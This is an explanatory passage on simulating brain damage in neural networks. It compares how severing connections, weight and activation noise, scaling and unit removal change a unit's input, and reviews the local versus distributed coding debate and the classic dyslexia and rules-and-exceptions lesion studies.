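Two commentaries published with the manifesto questioned whether its definition of "localist" draws a real distinction. *Some counter-examples to Page's notion of “localist”* (2000) objected that the definition relies on vague terms and so admits awkward cases. *Instance-based manifesto?* (2000) argued that the important difference is whether a model stores individual instances, which it can do with or without local representations. On that view, damage experiments meant to distinguish local from distributed codes test the wrong property.

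Specifying which items a code represents removes part of the vagueness. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), illustrate this with a well-known model of reading that has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. Each letter unit stands for one letter in one position. The letter layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit contributes to many words. If the unit for "time" is removed from the word layer, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word. Removing the unit for an initial t would instead weaken the evidence for every word that begins with t. Both lesions remove one unit, and whether the damaged layer counts as local depends only on how the items are defined.

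Coltheart's *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation* distinguishes a grandmother cell, which responds to one particular object, such as a person's own grandmother, from a gnostic unit, which responds to a category, such as all elderly ladies. Both count as local representations. But losing a gnostic unit could affect the recognition of thousands of people, which might look like damage to a distributed code if the experimenter counted individual faces.

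Plaut and McClelland also distinguish the activity that an item produces from the knowledge held in the connections. They note that most localist theories assume redundant copies of each unit, and that local units also respond weakly to similar items. In the reading model, for example, "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue". Under either a local or a distributed code, one item activates many units and one unit responds to many items, so recording unit activity will often fail to distinguish the two codes. Damage can help because it shows which items depend on a unit.

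In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed the responses of 14 face-sensitive neurons in monkeys. They found that the number of faces that could be distinguished from these responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons included, and concluded that the code was "truly distributed". But Page reproduced the pattern in a simulated network with a dedicated unit for each familiar face. A unit dedicated to one woman's face also responds fairly strongly to her sister's and hardly at all to a face very unlike hers, so it carries information about faces other than its own. Page concluded that if both kinds of code predict the same data, the data give no reason to prefer either. The same reasoning applies to the effects of damage.

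The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has been the most persistent advocate of local codes in this debate. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he argued that neurons with highly selective responses make local codes more plausible than most researchers believe. Plaut and McClelland replied with an estimate that about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region important for memory, respond to a given familiar object. The region has roughly a billion neurons, so two million would respond to each object, and each neuron would respond to perhaps 50 to 150 objects. Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate is a proportion of all distinct stimuli, so his reading would allow only about 500 possible stimuli in total.

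With two million neurons for each object, gradual decline in brains can't settle who is right about sharing. If a disease destroyed 10% of these neurons at random, each object would lose very nearly 10% of its neurons, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 percentage points. No single object would be lost while the others remained, even if each of its two million neurons represented only that object. Fodor and Pylyshyn's observation about particular facts is therefore evidence against a code with one or a few neurons per fact, but not against local codes in general.

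Plaut and McClelland have a better argument against local codes, which doesn't depend on damage. People recognise countless things they have never seen before, such as a new piece of toast, and a localist has to decide which of them get their own unit. A single unit for all toast would miss distinctions that sometimes matter. But if every piece ever eaten had its own unit, recognising the next piece would involve many units together, so the code for that piece would not be local. Bowers replies in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory was only ever about familiar items.

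Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, disputes the claim that trained networks use distributed codes by default. Supporters of distributed codes can still use that claim to argue that a gradual decline merely confirms what everyone should expect. But recordings from single units show that some trained networks develop local codes, depending on the type of unit and the task. His own group's memory networks learned distributed codes when they had to recall one item at a time and local codes when they had to recall sequences. He attributes this to the difficulty of holding several overlapping patterns at once, because the combined pattern doesn't indicate which of its parts belong together.

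### Measurements that would separate the codes

To find out whether items share units, an experimenter has to examine the individual scores that make up the average. The table compares a single-unit code with two extended codes, one in which each item has many dedicated units whose contributions add up, and one in which items share units.

| Measurement | One dedicated unit per item | Many dedicated units per item | Many shared units |
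|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of one item's output as damage grows | Intact, then gone | Fades | Fades |
| Items weakened by removing one unit | One, completely | One, slightly | Many, slightly |
| Losses of different items across random lesions of equal size | Almost unrelated | Almost unrelated | Related where items share units |
| Mistaken answers that resemble the right one | Possible | Possible | Likely if similar items have similar patterns |

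Detecting partial loss within an item requires a graded measure, such as the total input to the correct output unit or the share of a word's features that the network still gets right. Scoring answers only as right or wrong can miss this loss. In the shared code, a word with 60 of its 100 units left has lost 40% of its support but still counts as correct. Finding partial losses would rule out the single-unit code, but it wouldn't show that items share units, because a word with 100 units that no other word uses would lose support in the same way.

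A more direct test is to make many random lesions of the same size and check whether items tend to be impaired together. In a large network where every unit contributes equally, the correlation between two items' remaining support is the proportion of units they share. Two words with 50 of their 100 units in common would have a correlation of about 0.5, and two with none in common would have a correlation of about zero. Lesion size has to stay constant because larger lesions weaken all items together, whatever the code. The weights should also be similar in size and direction, because losing a shared unit that supports one item and opposes another weakens the first and strengthens the second.

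Errors that replace a word with a related one do not settle whether a network uses a distributed code, because a local code can produce them too. Hinton and colleagues found that damage often made their distributed network produce the exact meaning of another word, and Chater and Oaksford treat related errors as the real mark of a distributed code. But in a network with a local code, the word PEACH might activate the "peach" unit strongly and the "apricot" unit a little. If the "peach" unit is destroyed, "apricot" becomes the strongest response. Related errors are good evidence that the network treats similar items similarly, which it can do with either code.

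The most direct test is to remove one unit and measure every item, because the definition of a distributed representation refers to how many items each unit serves. Removing one unit takes 1% of the support from about 100 words in the shared code above, but from only one word if the units are private. No word would fail in either case, so the measurement again has to be graded. The experimenter should also discount general-purpose parts of the network, such as the toy network's only output unit, which affects every string but stores nothing about any of them.

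Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, ran a version of this test, but they counted errors instead of measuring graded losses. They trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, to copy a string of eight bits, flipping the last three bits if the first four were all 0 or all 1. They then removed each hidden unit in turn.

On average, about 2.6 of the 16 removals in a network caused no errors, and 4.8 harmed ordinary and exceptional strings about equally. Another 4.8 harmed the exceptional strings more, and 3.9 harmed the ordinary ones more. Averaging over these removals would have shown a moderate general decline and hidden their opposite effects on the two kinds of string.

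Medler and colleagues also examined what the units did before the damage. In one network, ten units responded to single bits of the input, three responded to the exceptional patterns, and three had no identifiable role. The researchers measured each unit's specialisation by how much its activation varied across inputs. This measure accounted for 78% of the variation in the number of errors caused by removing a unit. They concluded that a network needs some functional specialisation to produce a double dissociation. However, these networks had only 16 hidden units, which is well within the range where Bullinaria would expect small-scale artefacts.

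Medler and colleagues' second task, a set of logic problems, exposed a limit of the method. Removing one hidden unit from a nine-unit network caused errors only on "if … then" problems. The unit's activations showed that it also responded to "not both … and" problems, which the damaged network still solved perfectly. The errors therefore revealed only part of what the unit did, presumably because other units could compensate for its loss. They warned that they would have got the internal structure wrong if they had relied on behaviour alone. The link between specialisation and errors was also less reliable in a network with ordinary S-shaped units, where it wasn't statistically significant for total errors.

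Removing units in pairs would help detect redundant units. If two units can each do the same job, removing only one has no effect, but removing both does. The number of pairs grows quickly, though, from 120 for 16 hidden units to 499,500 for 1,000.

### What a gradual curve changes

The strength of the evidence from a gradual decline depends on which explanations are being compared. Suppose a network trained on 1,000 words still gets 95% of them right after losing 30% of its units. With one unit per word, it would get only about 700 right, give or take 15, so the result rules out that code. If the 95% is an average over many lesions, it also makes a bottleneck, a unit that every word needs, very unlikely. Such a unit would be missing from 30% of the damaged networks, so the average could hardly exceed 70%, apart from lucky guesses. Accuracy well above 1 − q, the fraction of units remaining,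 is therefore good evidence of spare capacity.

If performance declines smoothly in individual networks, and not just in their average, it is less likely that all items have the same margin. It is also less likely that the network is a Hopfield-type memory loaded close to its limit, because feedback in such a memory makes all the memories fail together. A smooth decline is therefore evidence against some distributed codes.

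Gradual decline is very weak evidence about whether a network uses shared units or many dedicated ones. Suppose a researcher thinks the two are equally likely, and expects a gradual decline with a probability of 80% if units are shared and 75% if they are dedicated. Observing the decline raises the probability of sharing from 50% to about 52%. Suppose the researcher then removes single units and finds that each removal slightly weakens dozens of unrelated items. If that result has a probability of 90% under sharing and 5% under dedicated units, the probability of sharing rises to about 95%.

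## What each kind of damage does to the signal a unit receives

The common kinds of damage all change the sums that a network's units compute. Some reduce a unit's average input, some only make the input unpredictable, and some do both. These differences can be derived with simple algebra.

### The input after damage

Take a unit that receives activations x_1, x_2 and so on through weights w_1, w_2 and so on. Leaving out the bias, its summed input is

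s = Σ_j w_j x_j

Most lesions are random, so damaging copies of the same network to the same degree gives a range of values for s. Their mean shows how far the damage shifts the input on average, and their variance shows how much the input differs from one lesion to the next.

Connection severing sets each weight to zero independently with probability q. Each contribution w_j x_j survives with probability 1 − q, so the mean of the sum is (1 − q)s. Each contribution has variance q(1 − q)(w_j x_j)², and these variances add because the cuts are independent. *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) gives the same formulas in terms of the probability of keeping a weight. It describes a training method that cuts a new random set of connections for every example, whereas a lesion cuts one set permanently.

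Additive weight noise adds a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each weight. It leaves the mean of the unit's input at s and adds variance σ²Σ x_j². This variance doesn't depend on the original weights, because a weight of 0.01 receives as much noise as a weight of 5. Multiplicative weight noise changes each weight by a random percentage, so large weights receive more noise and weights of zero stay at zero.

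Scaling the weights by a factor a deterministically changes the signal a unit receives from s to a·s. With activation noise, the signal's variance depends on all the weights into the unit, because noise is added even to silent sending units.

| Damage | Mean input | Variance of input |
|---|---|---|
| Connection severing, probability q | (1 − q)s | q(1 − q) Σ w_j² x_j² |
| Unit removal, probability q | (1 − q)s | q(1 − q) Σ w_j² x_j² |
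| Additive weight noise, standard deviation σ | s | σ² Σ x_j² |
| Multiplicative weight noise, standard deviation σ | s | σ² Σ w_j² x_j² |
| Weight scaling, factor a | a·s | 0 |
| Activation noise, standard deviation σ | s | σ² Σ w_j², drawn afresh at each step |

### A worked example

Suppose a unit has a bias of −2 and four inputs, all equal to 1, with weights of 2, 1, −1 and 0.5. The weighted inputs sum to 2.5, and adding the bias gives a total of 0.5. As in the toy network, the unit turns on if its total is above zero, so it is on.

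If an experimenter severs each connection with probability 0.2, the mean input falls from 2.5 to 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. The squared contributions add up to 6.25, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.25 = 1.0 and the standard deviation is also 1.0. Additive weight noise with σ = 0.5 gives the input the same variance, 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, but leaves the mean at 2.5.

With the bias still at −2, the average total is zero after severing and 0.5 after adding noise. Working through the 16 possible combinations of cuts shows that the unit wrongly turns off in 44% of severed networks. If the noise is normally distributed, the unit wrongly turns off in 31% of noisy networks.

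If the bias is −3 instead, the intact unit has a total of −0.5 and is off. Severing turns it on in only 10% of networks, those that lose the single negative connection and keep the three positive ones. Weight noise turns it on in 31%.

| Damage | Mean input | Standard deviation | Bias −2: wrongly off | Bias −3: wrongly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severing, q = 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 10% |
| Additive weight noise, σ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 31% | 31% |
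| Multiplicative weight noise, σ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 31% | 31% |
| Activation noise, σ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 31% of steps | 31% of steps |
| Scaling, a = 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | Always | Never |

Severing connections therefore tends to make this unit less active, while noise can make it more or less active. Bullinaria saw a similar contrast in his own networks, where weight noise made the total inputs change randomly instead of drifting towards zero.

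### When one kind of damage can stand in for another

Scaling all weights by 1 − q changes the mean input by the same amount as severing connections, but without the random variation. That variation matters less in larger networks. For n equal contributions, the standard deviation of the input after severing is √(q/((1 − q)n)) times its mean. When q is 0.2, this is 16% of the mean for ten contributions and 5% for 100.

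Bullinaria therefore suggests using scaling as a smoothed form of lesioning, so that a small network can imitate the effects of removal in a much larger one. If each model unit stands for a group of neurons, scaling can also represent the death of some neurons in every group. But he warns that scaling damages everything uniformly instead of damaging particular parts, so modellers need to keep track of which brain injury they are trying to imitate.

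Multiplicative noise can also imitate severing if the experimenter enlarges the surviving weights to make up for the lost ones. *Robustly representing uncertainty in deep neural networks through sampling* (2016) shows that random multipliers with a mean of 1 and a variance of q/(1 − q) match severing in which the surviving weights are divided by 1 − q. This correction is common in training, but with it, severing no longer weakens the input on average. In the example, it would return the mean input to 2.5 and raise the standard deviation to 1.25. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which severs up to 100% of the weights in chosen parts of language models, leaves out the correction for this reason.

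*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses multiplicative noise and compares it to the psychologist Gary Dell's model of speech errors, in which damage reduces all connection weights. The comparison is only partly right. The noise makes the signal less reliable, but multipliers that average 1 don't reduce a unit's mean input, so scaling the weights down would be a closer match.

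### Items with many active inputs

Of two items, the one more vulnerable to severed connections can be less vulnerable to additive weight noise. Suppose one item activates 16 of a unit's inputs and another activates 36 different ones. Each active input has a value of 1, and after training, each item gives the unit a summed input of 5, divided equally among the item's active inputs.

| Damage | Standard deviation, 16 active inputs | Standard deviation, 36 active inputs |
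|---|---|---|
| Severing, q = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Additive weight noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Severing connections reduces the unit's input to 4 on average for both items, but the input varies less for the item with more active connections, because each connection contributes less. Additive noise makes the input vary more for that item, because each active connection adds its own error. Multiplicative noise, like severing, causes less variation for the item with more active connections. Activation noise affects both items equally at this unit.

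The comparison depends on the two items having the same summed input. If each extra active input added 0.3 of signal, the signal would grow in proportion to the number of active inputs, while additive noise would grow only in proportion to the square root of that number. The item with more active inputs would then be safer under noise as well. The training set largely determines which situation arises.

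For the same reason, no single level of additive noise matches a given level of severing for every item. Even for a single item, as damage increases, the variance from severing peaks when half the connections are gone and falls to zero when none are left, while the variance from weight noise keeps growing.

### Losses shared between receivers

To any one receiver, losing a sending unit is the same as losing the connection from it. But a removed unit disappears for all its receivers at once, whereas severing makes a separate random choice for each connection. If w_ij is the weight from sending unit j to receiver i, unit removal makes the inputs to receivers i and k vary together, with a covariance of

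q(1 − q) Σ_j w_ij w_kj x_j²

Under severing, this covariance is zero. Suppose two output units each receive a weight of 1 from the same ten active units, and each output is right as long as it keeps at least seven of its ten contributions. With q at 0.2, each output fails in 12% of lesions under either kind of damage. If the network needs both outputs to produce a word, it loses the word in 23% of lesions after severing but 12% after unit removal, because unit removal always makes both outputs fail together.

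Shared losses can also affect competition between responses. If two rival outputs have similar weights from a unit, removing that unit weakens both and has little effect on which one wins. Because removing a unit affects every output it feeds, it shows better than severing connections that two responses depend on the same unit, while severing can show how much a particular pathway matters.

### Why researchers usually spare the biases

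A unit's bias sets its threshold and determines its output when it receives no input. Modellers normally leave biases undamaged, according to Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), who do the same in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*. In one of their networks, every unit had a fixed bias of −2.0, which gives a unit with an S-shaped activation function an activation of about 0.12 without input.

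Severing silences the unit in the worked example because its bias is negative and survives the damage. With a positive bias, a unit that had lost all its connections would stay on. If lesions could also remove each unit's bias, with the same probability of 0.2, the unit with a bias of −2, which should be on, would fail in 36% of lesions instead of 44%, and the unit with a bias of −3, which should be off, would turn on in 27% instead of 10%. Much of the difference between severing and noise therefore comes from the choice to spare the bias, which is a single number per unit.

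Guest and colleagues follow a common interpretation in describing weight scaling as equivalent to reducing a unit's gain, the steepness of the function that turns its input into an activation. The equivalence is exact only if the bias is treated the same way in both cases. In the example, multiplying the whole total, including the bias, by 0.8 gives 0.4 and leaves the unit on, whereas multiplying only the weights by 0.8 gives a total of zero and turns it off.

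Studies differ in whether they damage the biases. Wan and colleagues drop them along with the weights during training, while *Universal Approximation in Dropout Neural Networks* (2020) defines the same method so that biases are never dropped. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) simulates language models on analogue chips, which store weights as physical quantities and so introduce small errors. It disturbs both the weights and the biases in the affected layers. This difference matters when comparing damage studies, because two lesions with the same name and the same q can shift a unit's input in different directions.

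### Where the formulas stop

The formulas describe one unit's input when the activations sent to it are fixed. Damage in earlier layers changes those activations too, and the function that converts a unit's total input into its activation can turn random variation into a consistent shift. Many modern networks use units that output a positive total unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Wan and colleagues point out that if the total input to such a unit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, its average activation is about 0.4. Noise that averages to zero in the unit's input therefore raises the average signal sent to the next layer.

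S-shaped units show a similar effect. If damage changes a unit's total input from 2.2 to either 1.2 or 3.2 with equal probability, its activation falls from 0.90 to an average of 0.86. Noise thus tends to weaken strongly active units and, by the same reasoning, to make weakly active ones slightly more active.

In a network with feedback, it matters whether the noise stays the same from step to step. Weight noise is drawn once, so a given input pattern produces the same error at a unit every time. Activation noise of the same size is redrawn at every step, and averaging over 25 steps would reduce its standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.2. But Guest and colleagues note that adding it to the units of an attractor network at every step would also prevent the network from settling.

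*ASSERT* (2026) describes errors in image generators that run on analogue chips and turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The same weight errors are present at every step, so the mistakes they cause are correlated instead of cancelling out. The hardware noise did the most harm in the early steps, which formed the overall structure that later steps built on.

The effect of losing a connection also depends on its sign. *Monitoring Performance Degradation of Cerebellar Functions Using Computational Neuroscience Methods* notes that losing an inhibitory connection usually raises a unit's output, while losing an excitatory one lowers it. Guest and colleagues found that 43% to 54% of the weights in each part of their trained semantic networks were positive, so random cuts removed similar amounts of excitation and inhibition.

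In such a network, the mean can be a poor guide to what a lesion does. An input of 1 might be the sum of contributions of 10 and −9, or of two contributions of 0.5. Severing connections with q = 0.2 lowers the mean input to 0.8 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 5.4 in the first and 0.28 in the second. The first unit's input could end up far higher or far lower than before, so it would be misleading to call the damage a "weakening" of that input.

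### The kinds of damage researchers have used

Guest and colleagues surveyed a sample of influential models of brain damage, covering eight broad kinds of impairment. They sorted the methods of damage into five types: connection severing, weight noise, unit removal, activation noise and weight scaling. Most of the weight noise in these models was additive. Each type has a single setting for severity.

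The survey found no consistent relation between the impairment being modeled and the method used to damage the network. Plaut and Shallice severed connections to model naming errors in optic aphasia, a difficulty in naming objects by sight, while Tippett and Farah removed units to model naming errors in Alzheimer's disease. Botvinick and Plaut added activation noise to a model of people who muddle the steps of everyday tasks. Most studies set weights to zero or disconnected units without investigating the choice of damage.

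Published summaries sometimes disagree about which method of damage a study used. Hinton and Shallice damaged their model of dyslexia in three ways. According to Guest and colleagues, one of these was to add noise to the activations, but a table in Small's *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models* (1991) lists it as adding a random number to all the weights. These methods affect a unit's signal differently, because weight noise stays fixed and its effect depends on which inputs are active.

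Some experimenters also combine effects that the five types keep separate. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares silencing selected units with scrambling them, which means replacing their weights with random values from a range centred on zero. The width of this range depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs, n_in and n_out. Scrambling removes the learned input s, as cutting every connection would, and replaces it with noise with a variance of 2Σ x_j²/(n_in + n_out). Unlike a silenced unit, which contributes nothing to the rest of the network, a scrambled unit can keep sending meaningless signals.

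### Focal and diffuse damage

The formulas for severing and unit removal assume that each loss is independent of the others. A stroke violates this assumption because it destroys neighbouring tissue together. Neurologists call damage to one well-defined region focal, and damage scattered among many nerve cells over a wide area diffuse. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of diffuse damage.

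Clustering the losses can make a unit's input more variable without changing its average. In the earlier example, a unit receives 100 contributions of 0.1, which add up to 10. Removing each independently with a probability of 0.2 reduces the mean input to 8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the contributions are instead removed in blocks of ten, each with the same probability, the mean is still 8 but the standard deviation is 1.26. The same average amount of damage is more likely to leave some units almost untouched and others badly weakened.

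Small, a neurologist, complained that modellers carefully gave their networks plausible anatomy but then damaged them in implausible ways. In one model of aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by a stroke, the modellers added noise throughout the connections, which is diffuse damage. Small considered even the removal of hidden units focal only if the units were next to one another.

Small proposed describing a lesion by three choices. The first is what to damage: a unit, a weight or an activation function. The second is whether to select it by location or by value, for example by taking only the inhibitory weights. The third is whether to delete it, reduce or increase its value, reset it to an earlier value, or add noise. He thought that selecting units by their position in a drawing of the network might be the most realistic way to imitate a stroke, because stroke damage follows the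 layout of blood vessels and not the boundaries between mental functions.

To test the distinction, Small rebuilt a network by Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn that identified both the object in a simple image and its location. Separate groups of hidden units handled the two tasks. Focal damage in people can impair either ability, depending on where it occurs. In Alzheimer's disease, problems recognising objects appear earlier and are more severe than spatial problems.

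The damaged network showed a similar pattern. Lesions to the "where" part mainly impaired location, and lesions to the "what" part mainly impaired recognition. Diffuse lesions impaired both, but recognition more than location. Small suggested that Alzheimer's disease might likewise impair recognition first because of how the brain divides its computations, even if the disease doesn't selectively damage the areas responsible for recognition.

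The focal result is unsurprising because the network had separate parts for the two tasks from the start. The diffuse result is more informative but has several possible explanations. For example, recognition might have been the harder task, with smaller margins before the damage. Small also pooled the results of deletion, weakening and noise, so his averages can't show whether these operations had different effects.

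### Matching lesions to diseases

Researchers have proposed many links between kinds of simulated damage and kinds of brain damage:

| Simulated damage | Proposed counterpart in the brain | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting units | Destructive injury, such as a stroke | Small |
| Raising or lowering unit outputs | Changes in chemical signalling, such as dopamine loss in Parkinson's disease | Small |
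| Adding noise to unit outputs | Intoxication by drugs or by the body's own waste products | Small |
| Severing connections | Semantic dementia, a gradual loss of knowledge about words and objects | Lambon Ralph and colleagues |
| Adding noise to weights | Brain infection with the herpes simplex virus | Lambon Ralph and colleagues |
| Severing connections | Damage to white matter, the brain's long-distance fibres | Ueno and colleagues |
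| Adding noise to weights | Damage to grey matter, which contains the nerve cells' bodies | Ueno and colleagues |

These links are mostly analogies. Guest and colleagues tested the pairing proposed by Lambon Ralph and colleagues and found no support for it, because the deficits also depended on the training set. They also found no support for the white and grey matter pairing, which Ueno and colleagues had assumed without testing. A lesion that reproduces a patient's errors is weak evidence about the disease if other lesions would reproduce them too.

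Researchers working with newer networks face the same difficulty. *Modeling Neurodegeneration in silico With Deep Learning* imitates a progressive disease by deleting a growing number of randomly chosen weights from an image-recognition network. It suggests gradually weakening the weights or adding increasing noise as alternatives, but leaves open whether either would match patients' slow decline better than deletion does.

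The "ablation" and "zero" lesions in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) change the signal in the same way. Both set the selected weights to zero, and the paper acknowledges that both silence the units completely. It still gives them different clinical descriptions, comparing the ablation lesion to a total loss of function in the targeted units and the zero lesion to silenced pathways in an intact structure.

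Guest and colleagues do describe one case where the formulas give a reason to prefer a particular lesion. Some people with semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, a disease in which people gradually lose word meanings, tend to give the same answer each time they see the same picture, even when it is wrong. Fixed weight noise would produce this consistency because it affects the same input in the same way on every trial, whereas activation noise would make the answers vary. Repeating a test on the same damaged network could therefore help distinguish the two kinds of damage, even if they lowered average accuracy by the same amount.

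## Models in which the kind of damage made little difference

For years, most modellers treated the choice of lesion as a technical detail, even though different lesions change a unit's input in different ways. According to Guest and colleagues, modellers usually made this assumption without comment, but they had some evidence for it. Different kinds of damage had caused much the same deficits in simulations of reading, rule learning and visual search. In the visual search model, for example, Humphreys and colleagues got the same deficit by disturbing weights as by removing units. The reading and rule-learning experiments also suggest why the kind of damage might not matter.

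### Reading errors after three kinds of damage

Hinton and Shallice (1991) wanted to explain deep dyslexia, a disorder in which a person may read "peach" as "apricot". People who make these semantic errors nearly always make visual errors too, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Most earlier explanations assumed damage in more than one place, but Hinton and Shallice showed that a single lesion to a network could cause both types of error.

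In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe the original network before testing new versions of it. The original network learned to produce the meanings of 40 short words from their letters. Each meaning was a pattern over 68 units, which stood for features such as "made of metal" or "found on farms". Activation ran from the letter units through 40 intermediate units to the meaning units, which also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units. This feedback loop made the meaning of each word an attractor.

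Hinton and Shallice damaged the network in three ways. They removed random units from a layer, severed random connections between two layers, or added random noise to the weights. (This account of the noise agrees with Small's table and not with the survey by Guest and colleagues. Shallice worked on both reading studies, so it is probably right.)

A damaged network seldom produces a meaning exactly, so the researchers counted its output as a response only if its similarity to the meaning of some word was above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and its similarity to the next best word was at least 0.05 lower. They sorted wrong responses into four types. If the network saw "cat", the response "cot" was a visual error because the words share letters, and "dog" was a semantic error because both are animals. "Rat", which is related to "cat" in both ways, was a mixed error, and "mug" was an unrelated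 error.

Almost every lesion, whatever its kind and location, produced visual, semantic and mixed errors. All three were more common, relative to unrelated errors, than they would be if words were chosen at random. The only exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which impaired the network least.

Hinton and Shallice explained this mixture by the way the network separates words that look alike. "Cat" and "cot" share two letters, so they start the meaning units in similar patterns. To tell the words apart, the network develops a wide basin of attraction around each meaning. A meaning's basin is the set of starting patterns that settle into it. Damage between the letters and the meaning units can move a starting pattern into another word's basin. Damage to the feedback loop can instead move the boundary between basins, so that the normal starting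 pattern falls on the wrong side. In both cases the network settles on a complete but wrong meaning, often that of a word with similar letters or a similar meaning. Missing connections and noisy ones can both have this effect.

The same errors can occur without a lesion. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that people make both visual and semantic errors when they try to recognise degraded words. A network of this type made the same combination of errors whether its input was degraded or it was lesioned.

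### Testing the attractor explanation

Plaut and Shallice built a copy of the original network and five networks with different layouts, then cut between 5% and 70% of the connections at each of several sites. The table shows the errors of the network closest to the original design, averaged over lesions that left between 15% and 85% of its responses correct.

| Connections severed | Wrong words, share of all trials | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
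|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 7.3% | 46.7% | 14.9% | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 3.7% | 29.8% | 16.8% | 36.5% | 16.8% |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 0.3% | 0% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Wrong words picked at random | – | 29.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 52.2% |

Damage near the letters caused mostly visual errors, and damage nearer the meanings caused more semantic ones. In the second row, the share of visual errors is the same as for random picking. Plaut and Shallice still count these errors as above chance because they were 1.8 times as common as unrelated ones, compared with 0.6 times for random picking. The third row is weak evidence because an error rate of 0.3% over 4,800 trials amounts to about 14 wrong words.

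The site of the damage also had a large effect on accuracy. Severing 30% of the connections from the letter units left 21.9% of responses correct, whereas severing 30% of those from the meaning units to the clean-up units left 85.3% correct.

If attractors cause the wrong words, damage after the last attractor should make the network produce no word rather than a wrong one. Plaut and Shallice found this in a network with its clean-up loop at the intermediate units. Severing 30% of the connections beyond the loop reduced correct responses to about 14%, but the network hardly ever produced a wrong word.

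They then added a second network that turned meanings into pronunciations and had attractors of its own. Damage to the clean-up loop for meanings, which had caused very few wrong words before, now caused a substantial number. Damage to the new clean-up loop for pronunciations left about half of the responses correct, but again caused hardly any wrong words.

These results are good evidence for the attractor explanation. They are weaker evidence on whether different lesions are equivalent, because Plaut and Shallice severed connections in all these comparisons of layout. The evidence for equivalence comes mainly from the three kinds of damage in the 1991 study, and it concerns which types of error appear above chance. Two lesions could produce the same types of error above chance but in quite different proportions.

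As Plaut and Shallice's lesions became more severe, the share of unrelated errors grew. Adding a little noise and severing many connections would therefore probably produce different errors even if the kind of damage had no effect of its own.

Chance differences between networks can also look like effects of damage. When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, their network still read 75% of the food words correctly but no more than 34% of any other category. A second network, differing only in its random starting weights, showed no such advantage for food. In one of Plaut and Shallice's networks, severing 70% of the same connections left 78% of animal words correct but only 3% of words for body parts. An experimenter who applied noise to one network and severed connections in another could easily have attributed such a contrast to the difference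 in damage.

### Rules and exceptions

The next experiments used networks without feedback, so attractors couldn't explain any similarity between the effects of different lesions. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained small networks on the task that Medler and colleagues later used. The networks had to copy 224 of the 256 possible strings unchanged and flip the last three bits of the other 32, which were the exceptions.

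The table shows the strongest contrasts they found in a typical network with 16 hidden units.

| Damage | Errors on regular strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights by one factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Scaling each weight by a random factor | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
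| Severing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Severing a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

All three methods that changed every weight harmed the exceptions more. Removing a single part could harm either class more, depending on the part. The network had only about twice the minimum number of hidden units for the task. The cases in which removal harmed the exceptions less are artefacts of this small scale, so they do not show that the kind of damage matters.

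Bullinaria and Chater also found that the task could create apparent dissociations before any learning. In 10,000 trials with random weights, they counted 806 significant differences between regular and exceptional strings, when only about 100 would be expected by chance. A significance test that ignores this will make many lesions look more selective than they are.

In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater compared five kinds of damage in networks trained on rules and exceptions. In separate tests, they removed hidden units, severed connections, scaled all the weights by a constant, subtracted a constant from all the weights, and added random noise. In large enough networks, regular items survived longest under every kind of damage. They attributed the remaining differences to the randomness of the lesions, and concluded that scaling the weights gave the least noisy approximation to the other kinds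 of damage in larger networks.

### Drifting to zero and wandering at random

Bullinaria explains the common order by following the total input to each output unit as damage increases. Removal makes the totals drift towards zero, while noise makes them move up and down in a random walk. In both cases, the totals nearest the threshold tend to cross it first.

Suppose an output is correct as long as its total stays above 2.2. An irregular item starts with a total of 3 and a regular one with 6. As a large network loses connections, the irregular item fails first because it starts closer to 2.2.

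Now suppose the experimenter instead adds noise in small doses, each of which changes a total by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The doses partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total change grows with the square root of their number. If the noise is normally distributed, the chances of failure are as follows:

| Doses of noise | Standard deviation | Irregular item fails | Regular item fails |
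|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 34% | 3% |
| 16 | 4 | 42% | 17% |

The irregular item is always more likely to fail, but it is no longer certain to fail first. In some noisy networks, the regular item fails and the irregular one does not. Averaging over many lesions hides these cases, which is one reason the average curves for noise and removal look so alike.

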